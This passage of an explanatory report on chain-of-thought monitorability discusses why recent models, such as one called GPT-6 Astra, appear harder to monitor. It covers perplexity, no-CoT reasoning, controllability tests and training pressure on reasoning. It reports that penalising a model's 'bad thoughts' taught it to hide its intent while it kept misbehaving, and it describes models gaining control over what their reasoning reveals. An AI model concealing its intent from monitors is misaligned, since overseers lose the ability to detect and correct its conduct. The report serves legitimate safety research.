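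*Astra is hard to monitor* accepts that greater capability explains much of the decline but doubts that it explains all of it. Monitorability fell further than earlier trends suggested, and apparently nobody predicted such a large drop. The effect of reinforcement learning also seems to have reversed. It reduced controllability in the March study, but Korbak found that controllability rose during Astra's training. The post suggests that OpenAI may have accidentally put pressure on the chain of thought, or that the training data now contain many descriptions of how AI companies monitor their models.

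Pachocki's explanation suggests how indirect pressure could arise. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and software tools, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. A model that learns to control what it writes in messages may also gain some control over what it writes in its reasoning. This might also explain the reversal, because the OLMo model in the March study was trained only on mathematics. Pachocki also says that models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and that better pretraining has made them much smarter without written reasoning.

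### OpenAI's study of the model lifecycle

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, published on 10 November 2026, examines how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data affect two proxies for monitorability, no-CoT ability and CoT controllability. According to Inc. Russia, it covers models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra.

Lower perplexity in the base model, the model as it stands after pretraining, improved no-CoT ability. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. For a text of *N* tokens, its logarithm is

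log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) · Σ log *p*(*x*_*i* | *x*_1, …, *x*_(*i*−1)),

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki puts log-perplexity on the company's main evaluation text at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct next token, taken as a geometric mean, rose from 37% to 40% and then to about 45%.

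The link with silent reasoning makes sense, because in pretraining a model has to predict each token in one forward pass. Suppose a web page gives a calculation that starts with 7, multiplies by 3 and so on, and then prints the answer, 146, without any working. A model that can compute 146 silently will predict this page better than one that can't. Some of the ability that a no-CoT test measures therefore also helps to lower perplexity.

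This may also explain why the jump in Astra looked so abrupt. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's base models hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then began to improve quickly with GPT-5.3. If no-CoT ability follows perplexity, it should have risen suddenly as well, and a trend based on the flat years would not have predicted it. But the shape of the perplexity curve is uncertain. OpenAI acknowledges that it had little held-out text to test on, and a change in tokenization may have distorted the comparison.

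Some architectural changes also improved no-CoT ability. Astra's loops could therefore have contributed to the decline, but the finding doesn't show how much.

Reinforcement learning and model-generated data can also increase controllability. The reinforcement learning result agrees with what Korbak saw in Astra but differs from the March result for OLMo. The effect of reinforcement learning therefore probably depends on what a model is trained to do.

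OpenAI calls both proxies imperfect. A monitor depends on what a model writes, and no-CoT ability only shows what the model could do without writing. Dhoot and colleagues found that models usually mentioned the hints they used even when they could have decoded them without writing, so a model with a high no-CoT score may still be easy to monitor. A low score doesn't guarantee that a model is easy to monitor either. In Bürger and colleagues' experiments, thyroid diagnoses required written reasoning, but that reasoning left out some of what influenced the diagnoses.

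Controllability tests mostly involve harmless instructions about wording and format, such as thinking in lower-case letters. Following these is a different skill from leaving out a motive while still using the text to plan. Inc. Russia reports that in some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors. OpenAI still concludes that its models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as it scales them towards greater intelligence.

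### Better prediction, less written reasoning

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, extended this argument on 5 December. The post collects evidence that a base model's perplexity is strongly correlated with the no-CoT ability of the models that developers later fine-tune from it. It argues that improvements in perplexity therefore make models harder to monitor, and that architectural changes such as looping can add to the effect. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published perplexity figures, and draganover wants every frontier developer to publish the relationship between perplexity and no-CoT time horizons, as OpenAI has done.

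A correlation can't fully separate the effect of perplexity from that of other changes between model generations, such as the number of layers, but OpenAI's own study also links lower perplexity to better no-CoT reasoning. The step from better no-CoT reasoning to lower monitorability is less certain, for the reasons that make no-CoT ability an imperfect proxy. A model that predicts text better has less need to write its reasoning down, but it may still do so just as often.

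If the argument is right, developers face a difficult choice, because lowering perplexity is also one of the main ways they make models more capable. Even if a company avoided looped layers and never graded a chain of thought, its models would need written reasoning for fewer tasks with each generation. OpenAI said in Astra's system card that it would not let monitoring degrade further beyond some limit, which it did not specify, without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour generalises. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes testing monitorability during training and before deployment, and using isolated computing environments and other protections so that the company depends less on any one safeguard.

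### A penalty that changed what a model wrote

Training can also make a model harder to monitor by changing what it writes, even if the model gains no ability to reason silently. In OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), penalising a model's "bad thoughts" did not stop most of its misbehaviour and taught it to hide its intent. OpenAI therefore recommended against putting strong training pressure on frontier models' chains of thought.

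Counting only the misbehaviour that is explicitly stated in a model's reasoning would overestimate the benefit of such a penalty. The penalty makes the model write down its intent less often, whether or not it needed to write it down. The TC0 theorems and measurements of opaque serial depth would not reveal this problem, because both concern what a model can compute without text.

The damage isn't inevitable, however. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* describes earlier results on whether reinforcement learning harms monitorability as inconsistent.

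OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded chains of thought while training several models, including GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear reduction in monitorability, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.
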